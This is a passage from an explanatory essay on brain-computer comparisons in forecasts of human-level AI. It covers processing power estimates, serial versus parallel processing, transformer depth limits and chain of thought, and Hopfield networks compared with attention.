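# Brain-computer comparisons and the feasibility of human-level AI: processing style, memory, precision and processing power

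## What is being compared, and how forecasts use the comparison

A brain-computer comparison treats the brain as a computer to judge how close machines are to human ability. Such comparisons go back to the early decades of electronic computing. Carlsmith's (2020) report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists estimates of the brain's processing power, starting with one that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1958.

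In AI, the main use of these estimates is forecasting. If the brain does a certain amount of work per second and computers speed up at a steady rate, simple arithmetic gives the year when a computer will do as much work per second as the brain. Several well-known forecasts of human-level AI start from that year. "Human-level AI" here means a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can do, about as well as people do them. Carlsmith's examples include writing code within an hour to solve a complex problem described in English, and taking no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature* about as well as an average reviewer. A machine that could do all such tasks would count as human-level even if it were not conscious and its internal structure did not resemble a brain's.

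### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a brain cell that sends and receives electrical and chemical signals. The human brain has around 100 billion neurons; Carlsmith cites a count of 86 billion, give or take 8 billion, for adult men. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre called the axon carries the neuron's own signal away. The axon ends in branches that meet other cells at junctions called synapses.

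When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. At a synapse, it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and open channels in the receiving cell, moving that cell's voltage nearer to its own threshold or further from it. Neuroscientists often sum up the size of this change in one number, the synaptic weight. Synaptic weights change with use, and much of what a brain has learned is probably stored in them.

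Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, gives about 7,000 synapses per neuron, or some 600 trillion (6 × 10¹⁴) in all. Carlsmith uses a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes that the average neuron spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second. That is extremely slow compared with any electronic component, but there are so many synapses that they receive between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes a second across the whole brain.

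This account leaves out, among other things, chemicals that diffuse through whole groups of cells and the possible role of glia, the most common brain cells other than neurons. Carlsmith guesses that these add little to the amount of computing. He bases this largely on what computational neuroscientists tend to emphasise, and he admits that this emphasis could reflect outdated assumptions or limited instruments.

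### The parts of a machine

In a conventional computer, a processor carries out instructions, and a separate memory holds the instructions and the data. The processor fetches a number from memory by its address, operates on it and writes the result back. A regular electrical pulse, called the clock, keeps the parts in step. McGill University's teaching page *Similarities and Differences Between the Brain and a Computer* describes this arrangement as serial: one central processing unit performs one operation after another, and can imitate parallel work by switching rapidly between tasks. That description fits an old desktop computer well enough, but AI now runs mostly on graphics processors. These chips were first designed for drawing images, and they do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once.

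The usual unit for that arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This measure leaves out other things a chip needs, including enough memory and enough memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data per second that can move between memory and processor. Without them, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. All of Carlsmith's figures therefore assume that the rest of the machine doesn't limit the processor.

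People now compare brains with programs called artificial neural networks. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights are adjustable numbers that store what the network has learned. During training, an algorithm called back-propagation works out how to change each weight to reduce the network's errors. Running the trained network is a separate process that usually doesn't change the weights. Stone notes that scientists generally consider back-propagation an implausible account of how brains learn. Stone also notes that a real neuron's behaviour depends on the inputs it received a moment ago, while the usual kind of artificial neuron keeps no trace of them.

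Today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the transformer passes all the input tokens through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the numbers that represent each token, using information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token. The system adds that token to the text and runs the model again.

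### The forecasting argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom laid out the reasoning plainly. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, proposed to estimate the brain's capacity, extend the growth in processor speed into the future, and so calculate when computers would have enough raw power to match a human intellect. In general form the argument goes:

1. The brain does N operations per second.
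2. Machines will do N operations per second by year Y.
3. A machine that does as many operations per second as the brain is thereby at or near human-level AI.
4. So human-level AI is feasible around year Y.

Premise 3 is the processing-power assumption. Without it, the argument yields a date for some hardware and nothing more.

Bostrom's calculation shows how the steps fit together. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁴, a machine has to be about 67 times faster, which is six doublings. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom got a date between 2004 and 2008. His upper figure for the brain was 10¹⁷, which takes about sixteen doublings and gave him a date between 2015 and 2024. Raising the brain estimate a thousandfold therefore moved the date by only eleven to sixteen years. As long as growth stays exponential,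 even large changes in the estimate have little effect on the date, and a critic would have to raise it enormously to push human-level AI far into the future.

The roboticist Hans Moravec came close to asserting premise 3 outright. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) forecast that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. It also offered some evidence for the premise from thirty years of computer vision. Programs could track a white line at one million instructions per second and follow a road at a hundred million. New abilities had kept appearing as machines got faster, and Moravec extrapolated from that pattern.

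Neither Bostrom nor Moravec thought that computing speed alone would produce human-level AI. Bostrom treated software as a separate requirement. Carlsmith notes that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the other famous forecaster of this type, both recognised that the right software might be hard to create and offered further arguments about it. Critics who accuse them of equating power with intelligence oversimplify their argument.

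### Three criticisms that people run together

One can object that the brain is not a computer, that it is a computer very unlike ours, or that equal processing power does not give equal ability. These objections challenge different premises. In debates about machine consciousness, people similarly confuse separate claims. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of "enactivism", which can mean either that the relevant processes are not computable or that they are analogue computations, which a digital machine could emulate but not implement.

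One objection is that the brain is not a computer. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) argues that computers are by definition programmable and that brains, taken literally, are not. If the brain performs no operations, there is nothing for premise 1 to count. Miłkowski reviews the popular objections of this kind in *Why Think That the Brain Is Not a Computer?* and finds practically all of them weak. Even if Brette is right, the forecast can survive by replacing premise 1 with the weaker premise that N operations per second would be *enough* for a machine to do what the brain does. Carlsmith frames his estimates this way and says that they do not depend on the brain doing anything like a FLOP.

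Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge to study is made of steel. A builder could work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the steel's job, even though it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". Carlsmith's argument does depend on the assumption that sufficiently powerful computers can in principle perform the tasks, which he takes as given. Refuting that assumption would damage his argument far more than objecting to his definition of a computer.

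One objection is that the brain is a computer unlike ours. This objection accepts that the brain's computation can be counted in FLOPs but disputes the count. If one spike at one synapse is equivalent to a thousand FLOPs, an estimate that allowed one FLOP for it is a thousand times too low. The objection can also apply to premise 2, since a machine may reach N on its specification sheet but lose much of that speed waiting for data from memory.

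**Equal power does not give equal ability.** One can accept every number in the forecast and still reject premise 3 on these grounds. A fast machine still needs the right program. For a neural network, that means trained weights, and producing them takes data and far more computing than using them does. In a related debate (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec meant that progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer. If so, Hanson said, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest could greatly speed up AI.

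The same objection can also support an earlier date for human-level AI. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy also separated power from ability, and if he had been right, human-level AI could have come well before year Y.

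### Chatham's ten differences

The fullest popular statement of the case against the comparison is a blog post, *10 Important Differences Between Brains and Computers* (Chatham, 2007). Chris Chatham was then a second-year doctoral student in cognitive neuroscience at the University of Colorado, Boulder, according to Patheos' *Why the brain is not like a computer*. These are his ten points, with the lesson he attaches to each.

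| Difference | His explanation | The lesson he draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Brains are analogue, computers digital | Firing rates, synchrony and membrane voltages vary continuously | Missing this may have led Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert to underrate neural networks |
| 2. The brain uses content-addressable memory | A few cues bring back a whole memory; no address is needed | Psychologists wrongly treated decay and interference as separable causes of forgetting |
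| 3. The brain is massively parallel, computers modular and serial | Functions such as language spread over wide circuits | The search for a single "memory area" or "language module" was misguided |
| 4. The brain has no fixed speed and no system clock | Speed depends on axons, synapses, chemistry and recent activity | "Processing speed" in mental tests is a mixture of many things |
| 5. Short-term memory is not like RAM | It seems to hold pointers to long-term memory, and its capacity varies | The likeness that encouraged early cognitive psychologists was superficial |
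| 6. Hardware and software do not separate | Changes in the mind always come with changes in the brain | Models of thought must specify how neurons could carry them out |
| 7. Synapses are far more complex than logic gates | Signals are electrochemical, and many factors modify them | Neurons do not work merely as transistors |
| 8. The same parts process and remember | Neurons modify their synapses as they work | Recalling a memory slightly alters it |
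| 9. The brain organises itself | Experience reshapes it, and it repairs itself after injury | Brain damage is a poor guide to what the damaged region did |
| 10. Brains have bodies | People look again at a scene instead of memorising it | Psychologists are only beginning to understand how much the body contributes |

The right-hand column lists what Chatham was arguing against, mostly mistakes that psychologists made, or might make, by taking the metaphor too literally. He says in the opening lines that appreciating the differences may be crucial for creating AI. After that, he mentions AI mainly in two asides on its history, the one about Minsky and Papert and another on the failure of "symbolic AI", the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. He makes no forecast, so anyone who cites the list to show that human-level AI is far away is adding their own inference.

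His "bonus" difference comes closest to the forecasters' question because it concerns quantity. He says the brain is much bigger than any current computer, and that an accurate biological model would need some 225 million billion (2.25 × 10¹⁷) interactions, before accounting for the shape of dendrites or about a trillion glial cells. This is a number of interactions, not a rate, so it can't be compared directly with a machine's FLOP/s. It also describes an accurate model of the biology, which may include much more than the brain's abilities require. The glial figure is also outdated, as Carlsmith reports that researchers have corrected the old ratio of ten glia per neuron to roughly one.

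When a member of an internet mailing list reposted Chatham's points in 2011, Bruno Marchal replied that they count against a naïve comparison of the brain with man-made computers, but not against the hypothesis that a computer could emulate a person at some level of detail. That seems right. In terms of the three criticisms, most of Chatham's points describe the brain as a computer unlike the ones we build.

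### When a difference counts as distance

Chatham concedes that computers can do something similar to content-addressable recall by building massive indices. McGill University likewise notes that serial and parallel systems can each simulate the other, and that the brain does this when it handles language. In such cases, a machine can make up for a difference in method by using more operations, memory or time. At the doubling rates Bostrom used, a thousandfold increase in these requirements would delay human-level AI by ten to fifteen years. The forecast would fail if the brain had a feature that no amount of arithmetic could replace.

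A difference between brain and machine shows that the machine is far from human ability only if it matters for some task that people can do. If machines already do that task as well as people, the difference may still be important to biology, but it is not evidence of a shortfall on that task. If machines fail at the task, a critic still has to show that the missing feature explains the failure, since poor training could produce the same result, and that no practical substitute exists. The critic also has to compare the brain with the right machine. The computer in Chatham's list is a serial processor with separate memory, and a transformer running on thousands of graphics processors differs from the brain in partly different ways.

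## Serial and parallel processing

Chatham's third difference is that brains are massively parallel and computers are serial. Critics who cite it usually warn against comparing clock speeds. Electronic switches are much faster than neurons, but a brain uses billions of neurons at once, so these critics conclude that clock speed makes machines look closer to the brain than they are.

### Slow parts in large numbers

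Von Neumann's 1958 comparison of brains and computers dealt with machines built from vacuum tubes and early transistors. By his figures, a neuron needs about a hundredth of a second before it can respond normally to a new stimulus. A tube or transistor needed between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, which made it 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But a large machine contained only 3,000 to 30,000 active parts, while von Neumann put the brain at about 10 billion neurons, each taking up 100 million to a billion times less space than an electronic part. Multiplying speed by density puts a given volume of brain ahead by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, provided that all its neurons work at the same time. The blog essay *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) notes that a conventional computer built from parts as slow as neurons would take eons over calculations that brains do routinely.

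The neurobiologist Liqun Luo gave a modern version in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018). A personal computer does about 10 billion elementary operations per second. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 spikes per second, and the fastest synapses take about a millisecond to pass on a signal. Luo concludes that the brain does at most a thousand basic operations per second, ten million times fewer than the computer. Yet a professional tennis player can track a serve of up to 160 miles per hour, run to the right spot and return the ball within a few hundred milliseconds.

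Luo uses parallel processing to explain how the brain responds to a moving ball. The ball's image activates many light-sensitive cells in the eye, and within two or three synapses the retina's parallel circuits extract the ball's location, direction and speed. The motor cortex then sends commands to the legs, trunk, arms and wrist at the same time. A typical neuron receives signals from about 1,000 others and sends signals to about 1,000, whereas a transistor has three connections in all.

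The figure of ten million compares a whole processor with a single neuron. Across the whole brain, synapses receive between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes a second, at least a thousand times the number of operations Luo's computer performs in that time. Luo's figure measures how many steps can follow one another in a second when each step needs the result of the last. The number of steps in such a chain is its serial depth. Computers complete deep chains much faster than brains do, but that doesn't show which does more total work per second.

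### The 100-step argument

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that the slowness of neurons limits what sort of program a brain could be running. A simple act of recognition, such as naming a familiar object, takes about half a second. A neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to take in its inputs and send a signal on, so the brain recognises the object in about 100 sequential steps.

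Suppose a program recognised a face by checking it against 10,000 stored faces, one after another. At 5 milliseconds per check, a brain would need 50 seconds. It could only use this method if it made most of the checks at once. The 5-millisecond figure is rough, but the argument doesn't depend on it much. With Luo's fastest synapses, at one millisecond each, the limit rises to 500 steps. Even the simple line-tracking programs that Moravec described used a million instructions per second.

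In 1996, Simon Thorpe and colleagues obtained a tighter estimate of processing time by flashing photographs for 20 milliseconds and asking people whether each one contained an animal. The viewers had never seen the photographs before. Electrodes on the scalp detected a difference between trials with and without an animal about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. At 5 milliseconds per neuron, that leaves time for about 30 steps to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

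Long serial programs are therefore poor models of perception. This was a serious criticism in 1982, when much of AI consisted of such programs. But the argument limits only the number of steps, not the amount of work, since tens of billions of neurons can take part in each step. It doesn't count against parallel machines, and an artificial neural network with a few dozen layers fits the limit rather well.

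The argument also applies only to quick acts. Someone who thinks about a problem for an hour has time for 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each, so deliberate thought could still be a long serial program. The limit is specific to brains, because a fast serial machine can work through the pieces of a parallel computation one at a time. Whether it finishes in time depends on the total number of operations.

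### Computers are no longer serial

In *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2015) accepted that many parts of the brain are active in almost everything a person does, but called the idea that computers are strictly serial "woefully out of date". Even early desktop computers ran a hard-drive controller alongside the central processor, and manufacturers have since moved to multi-core processors and graphics processors. Marcus and two colleagues had suggested the field-programmable gate array as a starting point for thinking about the brain. This chip is made of many small blocks that engineers can configure separately and that can work in parallel.

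AI hardware has since gone much further in this direction. The V100 graphics processor does about 10¹⁴ operations per second, 10,000 times as many as Luo's personal computer. Faster clocks account for very little of this difference. Ulmann (2023) points out in *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* that clock rates have hardly risen in two decades, largely because power consumption climbs faster than the clock rate. Designers have gained most of the extra speed by running more operations in parallel. Frontier, the fastest digital supercomputer when Ulmann wrote, had 8,699,904 cores.

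The critics were therefore right that clock speed is a bad measure. By that measure, machines were ahead of brains in von Neumann's day. But the forecasts compare operations per second, which already includes parallel work, so the point does little to support the critics' case.

A better objection is that parallel hardware only helps with work that a machine can divide. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967. If a fraction s of a job has to run serially and N processors share the rest, then

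speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a job takes one processor 100 hours, 5 of which are strictly serial, then 1,000 processors can cut the other 95 hours to just under 6 minutes, but the 5 hours remain. The job now takes about 5.1 hours, which is only 19.6 times faster, and even a million processors would not get the speed-up past 20. Ulmann calls Amdahl's law, which describes this limit, an oversimplification for modern chips but still a rather good guide to the most that parallelism can achieve. The limit is less severe for tasks in which most of the work divides easily, as the arithmetic in a neural network largely does.

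Amdahl's law applies to brains too. Extra neurons can't shorten a chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before, and every step takes a brain some milliseconds. The machine therefore has its full speed advantage on the serial part of any task.

### The missing clock

The brain also has no central clock and no fixed speed, which is the fourth difference Chatham lists. Even the cerebellum, which helps time delicate movements, seems to keep time more like ripples on a pond than like a digital clock.

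Because the brain has no regular beat at which everything updates together, no single number measures its speed the way a clock rate measures a processor's, and a model of the brain has to account for when signals arrive. The brain could still be a computer. Ulmann describes analogue computers, in which the operator connects adders, multipliers and other elements directly to one another, and all of them work at once without a stored list of instructions or explicit synchronisation. Engineers had been calling these machines computers for decades.

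The brain's lack of a clock doesn't prevent a clocked machine from simulating it either. Programs routinely approximate continuous processes by advancing them in small time steps, and a processor running at a billion cycles per second completes a million cycles in one millisecond of neural activity. Smaller steps require more operations, so this difference again adds to the operation count.

A more specific complaint about language models is that transformers have no internal sense of time, as The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out. They label each token with its position in the text, which gives them order but not duration. In the article's example, ChatGPT can't carry out a request to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program. This is a real gap between a transformer and a person, but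 a call to the computer's own clock can fill it.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Critics used to object that computers are too serial, but the worry about transformers is now that they are not serial enough.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. If it has 100, a single pass can't contain a chain of more than 100 dependent layers, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups that someone keeps shuffling. The obvious way to follow the ball is to update its position after each swap. A longer shuffle takes more updates, but the transformer still has the same number of layers.

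In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) study how this restriction limits what a transformer can solve. They start from earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of simple logic gates can solve these problems with a constant number of layers, however long the input, as long as the number of gates doesn't grow too fast. Theorists believe that many ordinary-sounding problems lie outside this class. They include following the state of an arbitrary simple machine through a series of changes (the shuffled cups are an example), finding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets, and solving systems of linear equations. If they are right, no choice of weights would let a transformer solve these problems in a single pass for inputs of every length.

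A language model can get around this limit with "chain of thought", in which it produces intermediate tokens before its answer and each token becomes input for the next pass. In the cups example, the model could write down the ball's position after every swap, so it would need only one small update per pass. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps, depending on how many tokens the model may write for an input of n tokens.

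| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (some 10 for an input of 1,000) | Slightly more at best; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | Any task of following a simple machine's state, including the cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists through a one-way network |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

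The last row covers nearly every algorithm that people would call practical. So the limit applies to a single pass, and a transformer that can write for long enough isn't subject to it.

The proofs of the limits rely on conjectures that most theorists accept but nobody has proved. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, and a network with many layers may handle every case that comes up in practice. The proofs of what writing adds use a slightly modified transformer. They show that suitable weights exist but do not show that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice.

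### The serial scaling hypothesis

If written steps matter this much, counting total operations misses how many of them must happen in order. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue this in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, using Sudoku as an example. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so the solver has to work through them in order. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

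They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, planning and predicting physical systems, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows very slowly, roughly as some power of the logarithm of the input size. One example is predicting a row of cells that repeatedly update according to eight simple rules about their neighbours. In general, there is no better way to find a cell's state after a thousand updates than to work through them.

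The distinction between serial and parallel processing matters for the processing-power assumption because two machines with the same FLOP/s can differ in what they can do within an hour if one has a few fast processors and the other has very many slow ones. A forecast that gives each machine a single number treats the two as equal. Liu and colleagues complain that the literature on scaling AI models similarly reports computation as one total and treats width and depth as interchangeable.

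The evidence from working systems comes from other groups' experiments. On four sets of mathematics problems, a model that used its tokens for one long chain of reasoning did better than a model that used the same number of tokens for several short attempts and took a majority vote. In a simulated task of controlling a humanoid body, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one that was half as deep but sixteen times as wide, with 4 layers of 4,096 units.

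These results show that depth is often the better use of computation. They are weaker evidence that the tasks are inherently serial, because majority voting is a crude way to use parallel work, in which the separate attempts never exchange information. The theory also leaves this question open. Liu and colleagues argue that even school mathematics is likely to be inherently serial, since each calculation uses the results of earlier ones. But their definition concerns problems that grow without limit, and a school problem with eight calculations may be small enough to solve in one pass. They acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most of the instances that occur in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough.

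Adding steps to a computation doesn't always add serial depth. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it over many successive rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many rounds, if the network that removes the noise is itself limited to TC⁰. They connect this result with the observation that image quality stops improving after about 300 rounds.

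The reversal is most obvious in hardware. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* calls for processors with higher clock rates and less movement of data, roughly what computer designers pursued before they turned to parallelism. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which takes up the hypothesis, describes long serial calculations as close to the worst case for present chips, which are built for tasks that split easily into independent pieces.

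### The brain's own bottleneck

The brain is only partly parallel. Ulmann describes it as a multitude of small elements "all working in full parallelism", which may be true of the neurons, but people are very bad at doing two things at once.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For example, an advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second.

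The rate is also low when people only take in information, so slow fingers don't explain it. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study it before they start turning it. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take in the cube's arrangement, which amounts to 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Memorising binary digits comes to about 5 bits per second, and estimates for reading and recognising objects range from 28 to 50. The figure of about 10 bits per second is therefore loose by a factor of five or so, but this hardly matters because Zheng and Meister's estimate for the senses is 10⁹ bits per second, a hundred million times more.

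They attribute much of the contrast to a change from parallel to serial processing. The retina sends out a million signals in parallel, and the first visual area of the cortex processes them in some 10,000 modules, each covering a small patch of the scene. Parallel processing seems to stop further in. People who face two tasks at once have to delay the second. At a party, they can follow one conversation but not several. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage.

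*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimated rate of 10 bits per second counts only distinctions that change the result of the task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. The rate therefore measures the results of the brain's work rather than the amount of it. A chess program that examines millions of positions and then picks one of 32 moves also produces only 5 bits. The estimate gives no reason to think that 10 bits per second of computing would match a person.

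Zheng and Meister write that machines will clearly excel at every task people now perform, simply because their computing power doubles every two years. This is the processing-power assumption again, and their measurements don't support it. The measurements do show that people manage with a very low rate of output, so producing actions quickly enough is unlikely to be what keeps a machine from human-level AI.

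However, a serial bottleneck does not imply a fixed depth. The brain is full of recurrent connections, which feed the result of one round of activity into the next, so a person who needs more steps can keep thinking with the same neurons. According to The Transmitter, AI researchers ten years ago also expected recurrent networks to be the way forward for speech and language. They changed direction after the transformer appeared in 2017, partly because the error signal used in training tends to fade or blow up as it passes back through many rounds of a loop. Recurrent networks are also hard to train in parallel, so researchers gave up serial depth for networks they could train on an enormous scale.

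Writing out its reasoning gives a transformer a loop, but a narrower one than a recurrent network has. After each pass, the only new information that returns to the first layer is the chosen token, which carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A recurrent network passes on the activity of all its units. However, the transformer can look back at any step it has written, and it can write steps very quickly. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens computes a million layers in sequence, more than the 720,000 neural steps that fit into an hour of human thought. A layer isn't equivalent to a neuron's response, so we can't conclude that the model has thought harder than the person. But a shortage of sequential steps is no longer a good general reason for placing transformers far from human ability. To show that the narrow loop is the real obstacle, one would need to find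 a task that people can do by thinking silently and that a transformer still fails when it has room to write down the steps.

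## How memories are stored, recalled and counted

Chatham's second difference between brains and computers is that the brain has content-addressable memory, in which part of a memory brings back the rest. Critics who make the strong form of this claim say that only brains have it. A transformer that writes out its reasoning also needs to retrieve information, since it can use an earlier step only if it finds that step again among thousands of tokens.

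### Retrieval by address and by content

The physicist John Hopfield, in *Memory* (1982), compared a computer's memory to a library 100,000 storeys high, with one book on each floor. A reader can find a book only by its floor number. A person's memory of a friend has no equivalent of the floor number, because the friend's phone number, name or a shared experience can each bring back everything else.

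Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, set a stricter test. A content-addressable memory might return the full reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier from only "& Wannier, (1941)". An ideal one would return it even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

Ordinary software can pass this test by keeping an index of words and their addresses, as Chatham granted, or by comparing the cue with every stored item and returning the closest match. Hopfield made a narrower complaint in 1982, that computer hardware offered only simple kinds of content-addressable memory and programmers had to add any error tolerance themselves.

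Hopfield also thought that biological memories were less local than a computer's. If "Caltech" is written on one page of a book, tearing out that page destroys the word. If it is written across the edges of all the pages, one page in twenty can be torn out and the word is still readable. But a book has few edges, so more words have to be written on top of the first, and each becomes hard to read. Hopfield's network was a way to store memories on top of one another like this and still recall each one separately.

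### A Hopfield network, step by step

Each neuron in the network is either on (+1) or off (−1), and every pair of neurons has a connection. A memory is a pattern of ons and offs across the whole network. To store a set of patterns, the weight between neurons i and j is

w_ij = sum, over all stored patterns, of x_i × x_j

where x_i is the state of neuron i in the pattern. Each pattern adds 1 to the weight between two neurons that agree in it and subtracts 1 if they disagree. No neuron has a connection to itself.

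Suppose a network of eight neurons stores two patterns, A and B. Neurons 1 and 2 match in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2. Neurons 1 and 3 match in A but not in B, so the weight between them is 0. The network starts from a copy of A in which neuron 1 has the wrong state.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
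| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Damaged cue | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Input to the neuron | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | −6 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| State after updating | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

To update, a neuron adds its weighted inputs from the others. It switches on if the total is positive and off if negative. Neuron 1 receives 2 from each of neurons 2, 7 and 8, so it switches on. The other seven already have the right sign. The network has recovered A without searching a list or using an address.

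Hopfield showed why such a network settles down by defining a quantity that he called its energy:

E = −½ × sum, over all i and j, of w_ij × v_i × v_j

Here v_i is the state of neuron i. A neuron changes state only when its state doesn't match its input, and because the weights are the same in both directions, every such change lowers E. The damaged cue has an energy of −12, and A has −24. The network has a limited number of states, so E can't fall forever. Hopfield compared this process to rain running down a landscape and collecting in valleys. Each memory is the bottom of a valley, and a damaged cue is a drop that lands on the slope.

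Some of a Hopfield network's stable states aren't memories. When Hopfield stored 5 random patterns in 30 neurons and started the network from random states, about 85% of the runs ended in a stored memory, about 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and the rest stopped very close to a memory. When the network started from a memory with up to 5 of the 30 neurons wrong, it reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time, but with 12 wrong this fell to about 20%.

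The network can also store only a few patterns for its size. All the patterns share the same weights, so each acts as noise when the network recalls another. In simulations with 100 neurons, the network almost always recalled 5 stored patterns exactly. With 15, it recalled about half with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into quite different patterns. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per neuron, and later work gives 0.138. Adding patterns beyond the limit makes all of them irretrievable unless the network can forget old ones.

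Hopfield ran his simulations on a conventional computer, so they count against the claim that only brains retrieve memories by content. Pineda (2019), in *The Mode of Computing*, objects that such networks are only virtual machines. The computer still stores each number at its own address, so the distributed memory is "only simulated but not actual". That is true of the hardware and affects speed and energy use, but the simulated network can still recall a whole from a part, returning the same pattern as a physical one.

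### Attention is retrieval by content

The capacity limit made Hopfield's network impractical as a large memory. Researchers later raised the limit by changing the energy function so that a close match counts for much more than a poor one. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended this approach from on-off states to continuous numbers. Their update rule is

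new state = X × softmax(β × Xᵀ × state)

The columns of X are the stored patterns. Multiplying Xᵀ by the current state gives each pattern a score for how well it matches. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the highest scores. The parameter β sets how concentrated the shares are on those scores. The new state is the average of the stored patterns, weighted by their shares.

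In the eight-neuron example, the damaged cue scores 6 against A and −2 against B. If β is 1/√8, A's share is about 94% and B's is about 6%. Neuron 1 comes out at +1, which repairs the error in one step.

This is almost exactly the calculation at the heart of a transformer. In the operation called attention, the model computes a "query" for each token, scores it against a "key" for every token it can see, applies softmax and averages the "values" that go with the keys:

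attention = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V

Here d is the length of each key. Setting β to 1/√d and passing the patterns through the transformer's learned matrices turns the Hopfield rule into this formula. If a story mentions Anna's red bicycle on page 2 and the bicycle comes up again on page 90, a query from the later passage can match keys from the earlier one and retrieve "red". Every current transformer-based language model performs this computation many times per token.

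The strong claim is therefore wrong, though the link between the two formulas is easy to overstate. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the number of random patterns their network can store grows exponentially with d. With d = 100 and the settings they use for d = 20, their formula gives at least 40 billion patterns, compared with about 14 for a classical network of 100 neurons. But the classical network stores all its patterns in one fixed set of weights, while the new one keeps a complete copy of each pattern in X. The theorem shows that the patterns stay distinguishable, but the network still needs enough memory to hold all 40 billion.

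Attention often doesn't retrieve a single memory either. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention in a model's early layers mostly averages over all patterns, and in later layers over smaller groups of similar ones. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats ordinary attention as a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network. This limit leaves out a hidden state, and adding it back improved the transformers in the paper's experiments.

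The patterns in X are the tokens of the current text, so the equivalence covers only the text the model is currently processing. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights. People can also retrieve that knowledge by content, for example by asking which play contains a half-remembered line, but the 2020 result doesn't explain how this works. It also gives no evidence that brains use the attention mechanism.

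### The dollar bill

Some critics reject the idea of stored memories. The psychologist Robert Epstein, in *The empty brain* (2016), describes a classroom exercise in which a student draws a dollar bill from memory in as much detail as possible. Epstein then covers the drawing, tapes up a real bill and asks the student to copy it. The second drawing is always far better, even though the student has seen dollar bills thousands of times.

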